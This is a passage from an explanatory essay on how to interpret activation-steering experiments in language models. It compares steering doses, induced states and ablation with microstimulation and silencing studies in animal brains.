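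Raising the pulse frequency is a different way to increase the dose. In Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome's experiments, faster pulses at a low current tended to strengthen the directional bias instead of destroying it. *The relative impact of microstimulation parameters on movement generation* (Katnani and Gandhi, 2012) explains that the strength of a current mainly affects where neurons become active, while its frequency affects the timing of their activity. Faster pulses can therefore activate much the same neurons more strongly, while a stronger current also activates others.

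A steering experiment also has more than one kind of dose. Researchers can make the vector longer, add it at more token positions or add it at more layers, so a study that reports only the vector's length describes only part of the dose. Lengthening the vector doesn't change its direction, so at the layer where it is added, it doesn't spread to neighbouring units as an electric current does. But later layers can respond differently to a large addition than to a small one, and steering at several layers may bring in computations that steering at a single layer would not reach.

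### From mounting to attack

A larger dose can also change the kind of behaviour. In *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014) used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate a group of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Weak activation made a mouse sniff and mount other mice, both male and female, while strong activation made it attack. Increasing the light could move a mouse from sniffing and mounting to attack within a single encounter. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* summarises the sequence as mounting alone, then mounting with aggression, then aggression alone.

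A researcher who had used only weak light might have concluded that these neurons control mating, while one who had used only strong light would have called them attack neurons. Earlier experiments that stimulated the same region without selecting these cells produced attack but no mounting. A researcher who had seen both behaviours might have inferred that the neurons carry two competing drives and that the dose determines which one prevails.

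Later work from the same laboratory suggests a simpler explanation. *Distinct hypothalamic control of same- and opposite-sex mounting behaviour in mice* (2020), by Tomomi Karigo and colleagues, examines whether a male that mounts another male is trying to mate. The movements were little help, since a classifier that used only video frames of the mounting identified the other mouse's sex just 63% of the time. But as Caltech's *Love and Hate in the Mouse Brain* explains, males usually sing to females while mounting them, at a pitch too high for people to hear, and they don't sing to males. When a male mounts another male, a fight usually follows.

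Weak activation of the hypothalamic neurons produced mounting without song. When the researchers stimulated the region in a male that was singing to a female and mating with her, he stopped singing and began to mount her aggressively. The mounting at low doses may have been a mild form of aggression or dominance. If so, a single quantity rose with the dose, and the mouse mounted when it passed one threshold and attacked when it passed a higher one.

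The dose may also have changed which neurons were active. Lee and colleagues found that more light increased both the number of active neurons and the average activity of each. The group is also mixed, and Karigo and colleagues report that cells that respond more to males outnumber those that respond more to females by about 2.4 to 1. Strong light could therefore activate a different mixture of cells than weak light does. The change from mounting to attack could come from this different mixture or from an increase in a single quantity, and the change alone doesn't show which.

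The same reasoning applies when a model's behaviour changes with the dose. Suppose a small dose of the "loving" vector makes the reply to the painter warmer but leaves the disagreement in place, while a larger dose makes the model endorse the prophecy. Kindness might be compatible with honesty at the small dose and override it at the larger one. A growing tendency to agree could also produce both replies, if mild agreement softens the wording and strong agreement changes the verdict. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need evidence comparable to the song, such as whether the warmer reply at the small dose already expresses less doubt about unrelated claims.

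### Steering as a change in prior belief

A sudden change of answer can look like the moment when one value overcomes another. Bigelow and colleagues offer an account in which sudden changes arise from steady shifts in log-odds. They consider two hypotheses about how the model should answer, for example as a psychopathic character or as its usual self. Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

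The prior odds describe how strongly the model favours the character before it sees any examples. The evidence comes from examples in the prompt, each showing a question and an answer that fits the character. In this account, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence. An ideal reasoner's log evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N, but language models respond less and less to each new one. The researchers therefore use a power of N that is less than one:

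log-odds = b + a·m + γN^q

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, m is the strength of steering, and a, γ and q are fitted constants, with q between 0 and 1. The character becomes the more probable choice when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = ( −(b + a·m) / γ )^(1/q)

Suppose b = −8, a = 2, γ = 2 and q = 0.5. The table shows how often the model would answer in character.

| Steering strength m | No examples | Nine examples | Examples needed for 50% |
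|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 12% | 16 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% | 9 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 88% | 4 |

Without examples, the effect of steering would be hard to notice. After nine examples, the model is close to the boundary, and the same steering makes a rare answer the usual one.

The researchers tested this with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples and asked whether a statement was something it would say. The predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. Across moderate strengths, the probability of an in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve, as predicted. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

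The design of the questions is more informative than the shape of the curve. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general push towards "Yes" would have raised the score on one half and lowered it on the other. The vectors must have changed something closer to which character the model answered as. The equation also converts a dose into an equivalent change in the prompt. In the table, steering at a strength of 1 reduces the number of examples needed by seven, and increasing the strength to 2 reduces it by another five.

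The "prior" in the fitted equation is the part of the log-odds that doesn't depend on the examples, and it need not be a belief. A constant push towards in-character answers would enter the equation in the same place, whether or not the model represents a belief about its character. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the equation to average behaviour, and they say that it describes averages better than it describes the raw data. Even if steering does change a belief about which character to play, it doesn't follow that the usual assistant shares that character's values or was suppressing them.

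### Comparing doses between models

Hill's warning about measuring the dose matters especially when researchers compare models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited claims about 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built a vector for a concept, such as Paris, by contrasting sentences about it with neutral ones. They then measured how much more the vector raised the log-probability of words for Paris than of words for a control, such as Tokyo.

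Many studies multiply the vector by the same number in every model, although the lengths of the vector and the residual stream differ between models. In the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the raw vector was 12% to 27% as long as the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. The same multiplier therefore gave some models more than twice the dose of others, relative to the length of the residual stream.

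When the researchers used this raw dose, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the target word's probability, steering seemed to work better in larger models. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of these three choices. Without a correction, they could easily have reported it as an ability that emerges with scale. In a study of honesty or kindness, someone might have concluded from such a trend that larger models hold the value more strongly, when the trend came from how the researchers had measured it.

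Wu and colleagues' main correction was to set the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's length. The effect then rose with the dose, peaked at a low to intermediate strength and fell again. Stronger steering damaged the model's output in general, so the model no longer favoured Paris over Tokyo as clearly. A study that tests only one dose could therefore find a strong or a weak effect, depending on where that dose falls relative to the peak. The decline at high doses doesn't count against a causal effect at lower ones, just as the failure of 80 µA stimulation in MT doesn't undo the result at 10 µA.

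Setting the dose as a fraction wasn't enough, because the effect also depended strongly on the layer. When the researchers chose the layer and dose on some concepts and tested them on others, the chosen layer was about four fifths of the way through every model, and the share of concepts that passed all their controls was 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75% from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. At a hand-picked layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a dose equal to the full length of the residual stream, the shares were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, which looks like a decline with size. Testing on separate concepts matters because the dose with the largest effect in one sample ranks first partly by luck.

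After these corrections, the effect grew by an estimated 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This interval is compatible with both no trend and a moderate increase. The trend test covered only the five Qwen3 models, which the developer trained separately, so they may differ in more than size. Steering still had a clear effect in all five of the larger models tested, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

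Giving the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's length makes doses comparable, but even a tenth of that length may be a large change. If most of the length comes from activity that is the same for every prompt, ordinary prompts may differ from one another by much less than a tenth of it, and steering may put the model in a state unlike any it reaches by reading text.

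## Whether the induced state is one the system ever enters

When the "loving" vector makes a model credit a painter with prophecy, the reply comes from an internal state that the vector helped to create. If ordinary text can put the model in a similar state, the reply shows how the model behaves in that state. If no text can, the reply may only show how the later layers process activations unlike any that occurred in training, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the model weighs honesty against kindness.

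### Size, pattern and use

A steered state is natural in size if its activity is about as strong as usual. It is natural in pattern if the model produces that combination of activity without steering, and natural in use if later layers respond to it as they do when it occurs without steering.

An activation's length is the easiest property to check, but it matters less than one might expect. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* examined seven models and found that classifiers could recognise a concept almost as well after all activations were scaled to the same length, but could hardly recognise it from length alone. The study also turned the residual stream towards a concept by the same angle in two ways, either keeping its original length or letting it grow. At high doses, the models were worse at predicting ordinary text when the length was kept, so a normal length does not guarantee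 that a model will work normally.

An edit of normal size can change the model's answer through a pattern of activity that the model never produces itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for edits that copy part of one run's activity into another. Suppose a number h₁ in the residual stream is 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. Another number, h₂, would make the model refuse if it rose, but it is 0 for every request. The model normally refuses harmful requests through some other mechanism.

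An experimenter now copies activity from a harmful request into a harmless one, but only along the diagonal, where h₁ and h₂ change equally. The part of (4, 0) along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the harmless request ends up at that point and the model refuses it. This vector is shorter than the (4, 0) that harmful requests produce, but no request gives h₂ a value of 2. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the model's response. The edit has only activated a dormant pathway, but the experimenter might conclude that the model uses the diagonal to judge harm.

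Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases Makelov and colleagues found in real models to how those edits were trained and evaluated. In 2025, Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often move activity outside its natural range. They distinguish harmless departures, which are in directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways, as the change to h₂ does here.

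Even if steering produces a pattern of activity that the model often produces on its own, later layers may not use it as they normally would. Suppose a model stores how harmful a request is at the request's last word, but its later layers use that value only when the formatting marks the text as a user's request. If an experimenter copies a high value into the last word of a sentence from a novel, the activity at that word is a pattern the model often produces, but the later layers don't use it because the sentence isn't formatted as a user's request.

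### Perturbing a circuit along its own patterns

*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) applies the idea of a natural pattern to brains. It describes a space with one axis for each neuron's activity. The patterns that the neurons actually show during a task fill only a small part of this space, called the intrinsic manifold. An on-manifold perturbation moves the activity to another point on the manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it outside. The paper compares the experimenter to a Martian who can move every atom in a clock. The Martian would learn little about how the clock works by moving atoms at random, and much more by turning a whole cogwheel.

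Even an on-manifold perturbation, which gives one group of neurons a normal pattern of activity, breaks the usual relation between that group and the rest of the brain. Every useful intervention has to do this, since otherwise it would leave the system unchanged. A steered state therefore can't be natural in every respect, so researchers have to say which part of the system they are comparing with its normal activity.

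The distinction matters most when an intervention has no effect. If an on-manifold perturbation fails to change behaviour, either the activity accompanies the behaviour without causing it or the experimenter needs to change more neurons. If an off-manifold perturbation fails, the neurons might still control the behaviour through a pattern the experimenter didn't produce. Jazayeri and Afraz count these off-manifold failures among the least informative negative results.

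A random vector may have no effect simply because it points mostly outside the few dimensions in which the model's activity normally varies. This is another reason to use a vector from an irrelevant contrast as a control instead of a random one.

When an off-manifold perturbation changes behaviour in a specific way, it can be more informative than an on-manifold one. People who receive electrical stimulation in the primary visual cortex report spots of light unlike anything they normally see. Yet strong stimulation there makes an animal look reflexively towards a particular place, so the circuits that direct its gaze can work even when visual activity is abnormal in some respects. However, Jazayeri and Afraz think off-manifold experiments are most useful once researchers already understand the system. When a laser stimulated single colour receptors in the human eye, people saw a wide range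 of colours, including some they had never experienced. Someone who started with that experiment might have missed the principle that colour vision depends on three types of receptor.

The columns in MT helped those experiments because activity within a column tends to rise and fall together. Even a crude current that raises all of it at once produces a pattern fairly close to one that moving dots produce.

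The timing of activity also has to be natural. A pattern that normally appears late in a trial is unnatural if an experimenter produces it at the start, even though the brain often enters that state. Steering that adds the same vector at every token raises a similar problem, because the addition stays constant while a direction's natural strength can change during a reply. In the unsteered reply to the user who saw messages from a dead grandfather, the "loving" direction was strong at first and weaker later.

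Vinograd and colleagues (2024) tested whether a brain circuit can sustain an artificial change in its activity through its own dynamics. They studied the hypothalamic region where weak stimulation makes male mice mount and strong stimulation makes them attack. Their recordings suggested that activity there can settle at any point along a line and stay near that point, and that its position may represent the intensity of an aggressive state. The mice watched other mice fight while their own heads were held still, which let the researchers activate individually chosen neurons with light.

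When the experimenters stimulated neurons that contribute to the line, each pulse of light moved the activity further along it, and the activity persisted after the light went off. When they pushed the activity away from the line, it quickly returned. Both kinds of stimulation were artificial, but only the first produced a state that the circuit maintained. Because the mice were only watching a fight, the experiment is better evidence of how the circuit holds a state than of how that state controls aggression.

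### Natural movements or hijacked muscles

A long dispute about the motor cortex shows how hard it is to judge from behaviour whether an induced state is natural. Experimenters had traditionally stimulated this area with bursts of less than 50 milliseconds, which make muscles twitch. In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) stimulated it for half a second, because reaching and grasping, and the neural activity that accompanies them, last about that long.

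The monkeys made complex movements that looked purposeful. At one site described by Graziano and colleagues, stimulation made a monkey close its hand into a grip, move it to its mouth from wherever it started, and open its mouth. Stimulating other sites moved the arm to other postures, and together the sites formed a map of hand positions around the body. One interpretation is that the stimulation activated a natural action such as feeding, and the brain then adapted the movement to the hand's starting position.

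In *Hijacking cortical motor output with repetitive microstimulation*, Griffin, Hudson and colleagues (2011) proposed that the current instead replaces the neurons' natural activity. They stimulated 42 sites in two monkeys with half-second trains of 60 or 120 microamp pulses and recorded the electrical activity of the arm muscles. If the current added to a natural command, a muscle that was already active should have ended up more active than one that had been at rest.

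In one example, activity in the muscles that extend the wrist was about 295 microvolts when the monkey held its wrist extended and about 53 when the wrist was flexed. Stimulation brought the activity to 827 microvolts in both cases. If it had added the same amount each time, activity in the flexed position would have reached only 585. For 41 pairs of site and muscle, stimulation raised the muscle's activity from one starting position and lowered it from another. The levels reached from the two positions were almost the same (correlation 0.92, slope 0.99).

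This offers a simpler explanation of why the hand always reaches the mouth. If the current fixes the activity of every arm muscle, the arm will settle where those muscles balance, wherever it started. Reaching the same position from different starting points therefore doesn't show that the current activated a goal. Similarly, a steered model that gives affectionate replies to many different prompts may be pursuing the user's comfort, or the vector may be fixing some features of the text regardless of what the user wrote.

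Researchers can detect replacement by checking whether the original input still affects the output. In MT at 10 microamps, the monkeys' choices depended on the dots' motion as steeply as before, so the current can't have replaced all the signals about motion. For a steering vector, researchers can plot the log-odds with steering against the log-odds without it across many prompts. Addition gives a line with a slope of 1, and complete replacement gives a flat line, which would be disruption combined with a strong response bias.

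Artificially stimulated neurons still act through real connections. *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* compared the muscle patterns that stimulation produced with those that nearby neurons signalled when monkeys moved on their own. In two motor areas, the strongest patterns matched for 24 of 83 recorded units (29%), compared with one in six expected by chance. Natural activity and artificial stimulation seem to activate a shared set of muscle patterns, although the strongest patterns didn't match for most units.

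*Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns* (Capaday, 2022) found that short and long stimulation activated the same muscles in anaesthetised cats. Capaday concludes that the output encodes patterns of muscle activation, not controlled limb trajectories. Other researchers still describe the effects in terms of actions, for example in *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements*, a study of rats. Both sides agree that stimulation reveals something about the wiring, but they disagree about whether it reveals what the area normally commands.

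### An edited value that the model goes on to use

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Darve, directly tests whether a model uses an edited state as it would a natural one. Suppose a model keeps a running total, currently 3, and an experimenter changes the internal total to 5 but leaves the written "3" in place. If the model computes from the edited total, it should answer 7 when told to add 2 and 10 when told to double the total. An edit that only pushed the model towards "7" would give the right answer to the first instruction but not the second.

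The researchers used a task with eight possible states. Each state has a visible part, which takes one of four values depending on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on the order of the moves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move, under two sets of rules. They then edited the activations at the token for the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28, to represent the opposite bit. They confined the edit to 16 of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions and left the printed token unchanged.

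When the original and edited states should lead to different next bits, the model followed the edited state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under the other. The rate was about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. Later analysis showed that one dimension was enough under the first set of rules and two under the second.

The edit could still have pushed the model towards a particular next bit. The researchers therefore kept the edited state and changed the upcoming move, using pairs of moves that should give different results. The model's answer matched the result of the actual move more often than that of the alternative, by 57 percentage points under the first rules and 68 under the second. A constant push towards one bit would give a difference of zero.

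They also copied in activity from another run that had really been in the edited state, but whose next move had led to the opposite bit. If the copied activity already contained that run's next answer, the model should have repeated it. Instead, the model followed the current move 80% of the time under the first rules and 90% under the second. A version of Mistral-7B with the same training passed all these tests more clearly, following the edited state 93% and 94% of the time.

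When the Qwen model wrote its own sequence of states, the edit changed the next state in 66% of cases under the first rules and 90% under the second. It also carried through to the final answer in 72% and 85%, respectively. The researchers scored only sequences that were correct up to the edit, which excluded about half of those under the first rules.

The effect of the edit depended on how the model was trained. The hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token in every version of the model, because it was the printed token. But the original model and one trained only on final answers stayed at chance when the researchers edited the bit.

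### Steering at the size of a natural change

The same researchers then tested an ordinary steering method, adding a function vector. This vector is the average output of a few attention heads while a model performs a task, and adding it can make the model perform that task in a new context. In the state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases under the first rules, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the change it made was more than twice as large as the direct edit's, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the dimensions that held the state. The two interventions therefore had similar effects on the answer but changed the model in very different ways.

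A closer comparison used tasks that models can do without special training. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate from English to Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples, either with the right answers or with the same answers shuffled among the questions. Steering had to restore the right behaviour on the shuffled prompts.

The natural change was the difference in activity at the last token between the correct and shuffled prompts. Copying the activity from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the other results as fractions of that improvement.

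| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activity copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

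At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, it had almost no effect. Copying the natural activity at that layer also had almost no effect, so the steering vector can't have worked by recreating that activity there.

In Llama, the only large vector that helped was the one for the right task, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. In Qwen, a large vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one. Even in Llama, the vector that helped pointed in a different direction from the natural change, and enlarging the natural change had a slightly negative effect.

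The researchers also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the addition had quickly produced a state that the model could sustain without the vector, the effect should have survived the subtraction, as activity in the mice persisted after the light went off. In all 14 cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. By that depth, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer.

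These results have a narrower scope than the ratio of 77 suggests. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words, so the natural difference between them may be small compared with that between ordinary prompts. The researchers also chose one task and layer for each model because steering worked well there. In both models, they took the vector from heads in later layers than the one where they added it. At the chosen layer, the model may not yet have worked out the task at the last token, which would explain why copying that token's activity had no effect. The task could also be represented at the earlier tokens, which still came from the shuffled prompt.

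### Similar shifts with different effects

Copying natural activity at a single layer can work if researchers choose the right position. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. They suspected that the model stores a judgment of its answer at the line break right after the answer, before it reads the instruction to give a rating. Copying the activity at this line break from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Copying from an answer with similar confidence had much less effect, and swaps at the next token did not transfer confidence.

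They also steered at both positions, using the difference in activity between the 25 most and 25 least confident answers. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. In another test, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average, which made the model's confidence collapse. Restoring the original activity at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none (−1.4%).

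By the researchers' measures, the interventions moved the activity about equally far from its original state at both positions. If the ratings had changed only because the activity was unusual, both positions should have shown the effect. The comparison is a good control for general disruption, and it shows that the effect of an unnatural edit can depend on a real feature of how the model works.

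Kumaran and colleagues write that every intervention stayed within the normal range, but their measurements show this only for the weaker of the two main steering doses. The stronger dose kept the length of the activity vector within its normal range but changed its direction more than switching questions usually does. The cosine between the steered and original activity was only 0.992 to 0.995, while the cosine between the activity for two different questions was usually at least 0.998.

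These cosines also show how small natural variation can be. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.998 differ by about 6% of that length, while the stronger dose added a vector 15% as long as the residual stream. The dose in the painting case was 10%, but that was a different model, where ordinary prompts may produce more or less variation. A cosine also measures only how far the activity moved, not whether ordinary prompts ever move it in that direction. A better test would compare the shift along the steering vector with how much the activity varies along that vector across ordinary prompts.

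### A similar test for a value

The state-tracking test provides stronger evidence than a changed answer alone because the same edit must produce different answers under different instructions, each predicted in advance. Values don't follow an exact rule as moves do, but researchers can measure how kindness affects the unsteered model's answers and require the edit to have the same effects.

Suppose a model has drafted a candid reply and an indulgent reply to the painter. Researchers rewrite the indulgent reply to be kinder, without changing how honest it is, and record how the model's choice changes under several instructions. They then restore the original reply and copy in only the part of the model's activity from the kinder version that seems to represent the extra kindness. This keeps the edit to a natural size. The table shows the expected change in the log-odds of naming the candid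 reply, assuming the edit lowers them by 1.6 in the ordinary case.

| Question to the model | Edit changes the represented kindness | Edit pushes towards the indulgent reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply should the painter get? | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Which reply should be deleted? | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Which should be sent, if there is a 50% chance that the painter reads it? | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Which should go in a file that the painter will never see? | 0 | −1.6 |

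The middle column assumes that the model gives kindness weight in proportion to the chance that the painter reads the reply. If the rewritten replies show otherwise, researchers should use the measured changes instead. An edit that matched those changes would be hard to explain as a push towards one reply, because the same activity would have raised, lowered or left unchanged the log-odds of the candid reply, depending on what kindness required. Such a match would show that the model can use the edited activity as a representation of kindness to the painter, although a model playing a kind character could pass the same test.

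## Whether the unsteered model uses the unit

An edit could pass all of these tests even if the unsteered model never uses the edited activity when it produces a reply. Amplifying a unit shows what a model does when the unit is more active than usual, but not how active the unit usually is or whether that usual activity affects the model's replies.

Let u be the unit's activity in an ordinary run, κ the change in log-odds for each unit of activity, and L₀ the contribution of everything else:

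log-odds = L₀ + κu

Adding α to the unit's activity u changes the log-odds by κα, whatever the value of u. In the unsteered model, the unit contributes κu. If κ = 2, that contribution is 0 when u is normally 0 and 3 when u is normally 1.5. Steering measures κ, but we also need u to learn what the unit does in ordinary runs.

The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky makes the same point about brains in Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. He argues that manipulating a circuit may show that it can perform a function, but not that it normally does.

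In logic, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it. The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay by Grace Lindsay, points out that neuroscientists use the terms more loosely. They might call a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, although the mouse also needs lungs. Claims about necessity need a similar qualification. Here, a unit is necessary for a choice in a given situation if the model would have made that choice less often without the unit's contribution. Three observations together would support this:

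- The unit is active in ordinary cases of the behaviour.
- Among similar cases, its activity predicts what the model chooses.
- Suppressing it changes the choice.

A unit's activity may predict a choice without helping to cause it, for example if it copies a decision made elsewhere. Suppressing the unit is meant to rule this out, but experiments on animals show that suppression can make a component look less or more important than it is.

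### Silencing an area that predicts decisions

When a monkey judges which way dots are moving, neurons in its lateral intraparietal area (LIP) become gradually more or less active as the evidence accumulates. Their activity predicts the monkey's choice, and stimulating them shifts it, so before 2016 LIP looked like a good candidate for where monkeys make this decision. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether monkeys need this activity.

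They recorded from LIP and from the motion area MT in two monkeys, and measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the motion was the same. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, neurons averaged 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, at sites where they had found the typical responses, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing.

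Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions. LIP predicted their decisions better than MT did, but they could make those decisions without LIP. Silencing it reduced their sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and didn't bias their choices.

The drug did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often. So the lack of an effect on motion judgments didn't mean that the injections had failed.

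*Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* (Zhou and Gu, 2022) describes similar cases in monkeys judging which way they are travelling. Activity in the ventral intraparietal area closely follows these judgments, but silencing the area had no significant effect on them. A neighbouring visual area carries signals about self-motion from both the eyes and the inner ear. Silencing it made judgments based on vision several times worse, but raised the smallest detectable change in direction by only about 10% when the monkeys relied on the inner ear. One area can therefore carry two relevant signals while the animal depends on only one of them.

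Katz and colleagues acknowledged that other areas might compensate for the loss of LIP, but they found no signs of this within or across sessions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the earlier injections had missed too many of the relevant neurons. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in one hemisphere of four monkeys and analyzed the first trials of each session separately.

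All four monkeys became biased against targets on the opposite side. In sessions with a clear bias, they initially chose correctly about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side, and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias faded gradually and was nearly gone after 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that causation does not imply necessity. A component may normally contribute to a decision even if the animal can soon manage without it.

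An experimenter can reveal a hidden contribution by removing the possible substitutes too. *Methods matter* gives an example from two brain areas that control eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one makes the eyes move. Permanent damage to one impairs eye movements only temporarily, while damage to both has a lasting effect. An experimenter who damaged only one area at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

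### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

Suppressing a component can also change behaviour that the component doesn't normally control. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb severely impaired this skill in all five rats tested. Activating the same area with light also disrupted the skill. By the usual reasoning, these results would show that the rats needed their motor cortex to perform it.

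But rats could still perform the lever-pressing task after permanent damage to the motor cortex. According to Scientific American, the researchers discovered this after accidentally damaging one rat's motor cortex during an injection. They then destroyed it completely, and ten days later the rat could still press the lever correctly. It hadn't practised in the meantime, so it was unlikely to have relearned the task with another part of its brain.

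The researchers found the same contrast in zebra finches, where they could investigate the cause. They injected muscimol to silence Nif, a brain area that sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. Within about 20 minutes, adult birds were producing unstructured sounds like those of young birds that haven't learned to sing. Birds with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

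Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Destroying Nif suddenly removed part of HVC's input, and HVC's activity dropped. The activity and the song then recovered over hours and days. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit instructive if it provides essential information for a behaviour, and permissive if it doesn't but the behaviour still suddenly fails without it. They conclude that, in these skills, the influence they had found in Nif and motor cortex "is not exercised under normal conditions".

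Two members of the team, Wolff and Ölveczky, later reviewed the assumptions behind such experiments in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018). They warn more generally that the results are hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network, where the effect of an intervention includes the response of everything connected to its target.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates some of these possibilities. The researchers trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials, which severely impaired detection. Next, they silenced it throughout each session for six days, and the mice had largely recovered on the first full day. When the researchers went back to occasional silencing,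 the impairment returned.

If the visual cortex had only supplied background input to another area, and that area had adjusted to losing it, occasional silencing should no longer have mattered. The researchers conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for this task but can use another route when the cortex is unavailable for long enough.

A language model doesn't recover overnight, because its weights stay the same between runs. But ablation can disrupt it much as silencing Nif disrupted song. Suppose a unit always has the value t = 3, and a later component outputs max(0, H + t − 3), where H is the harm of a request. The output normally equals H. If an experimenter sets the unit to zero, the output becomes zero for every request with a harm of 3 or less, and the model may start accepting mildly harmful requests. The unit then looks like a harm detector, although it normally has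 the same value for every request.

Replacing the unit's activity with its average across many requests avoids this mistake. If the unit only supplies a constant, the replacement won't change the model's choice, but if it carries the information about harm, the model will no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers should therefore compare the effects of setting the unit to zero and setting it to its average before concluding that the model uses the unit's information.

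### Compensation inside a language model

Language models can also compensate for a missing component within a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

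In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution when an earlier one stopped supporting the answer. Other late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 2.0 to an answer's score, removing it might therefore lower the score by only 0.6:

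total change = −2.0 + 1.4 = −0.6

Someone who measured only the final change would underestimate the layer's contribution in the intact model by more than two-thirds. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found imperfect compensation for individual attention heads.

Researchers can prevent compensation by holding the later layers at their values from before the ablation, but this measures only the component's direct contribution to the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers contribute almost nothing directly but have large effects through later layers. Measuring both the direct and the total effect is therefore more informative than measuring either alone.

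These experiments concern factual recall, so we don't know how strongly models compensate when they choose between a candid reply and a kind one. Compensation is still a reasonable worry, because when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's recorded activity, another direction tracked the model's preferences under different personas nearly as well. If ablating a "kindness" unit leaves the painter's reply unchanged, the model may not have been using that unit, or a second unit may have taken its place. Ablating both would help distinguish these possibilities, as damaging both eye-movement areas did in monkeys.

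### Models that recover from steering

Compensation can also reduce the effect of amplification. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one run, they amplified a learned feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate a probability. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on.

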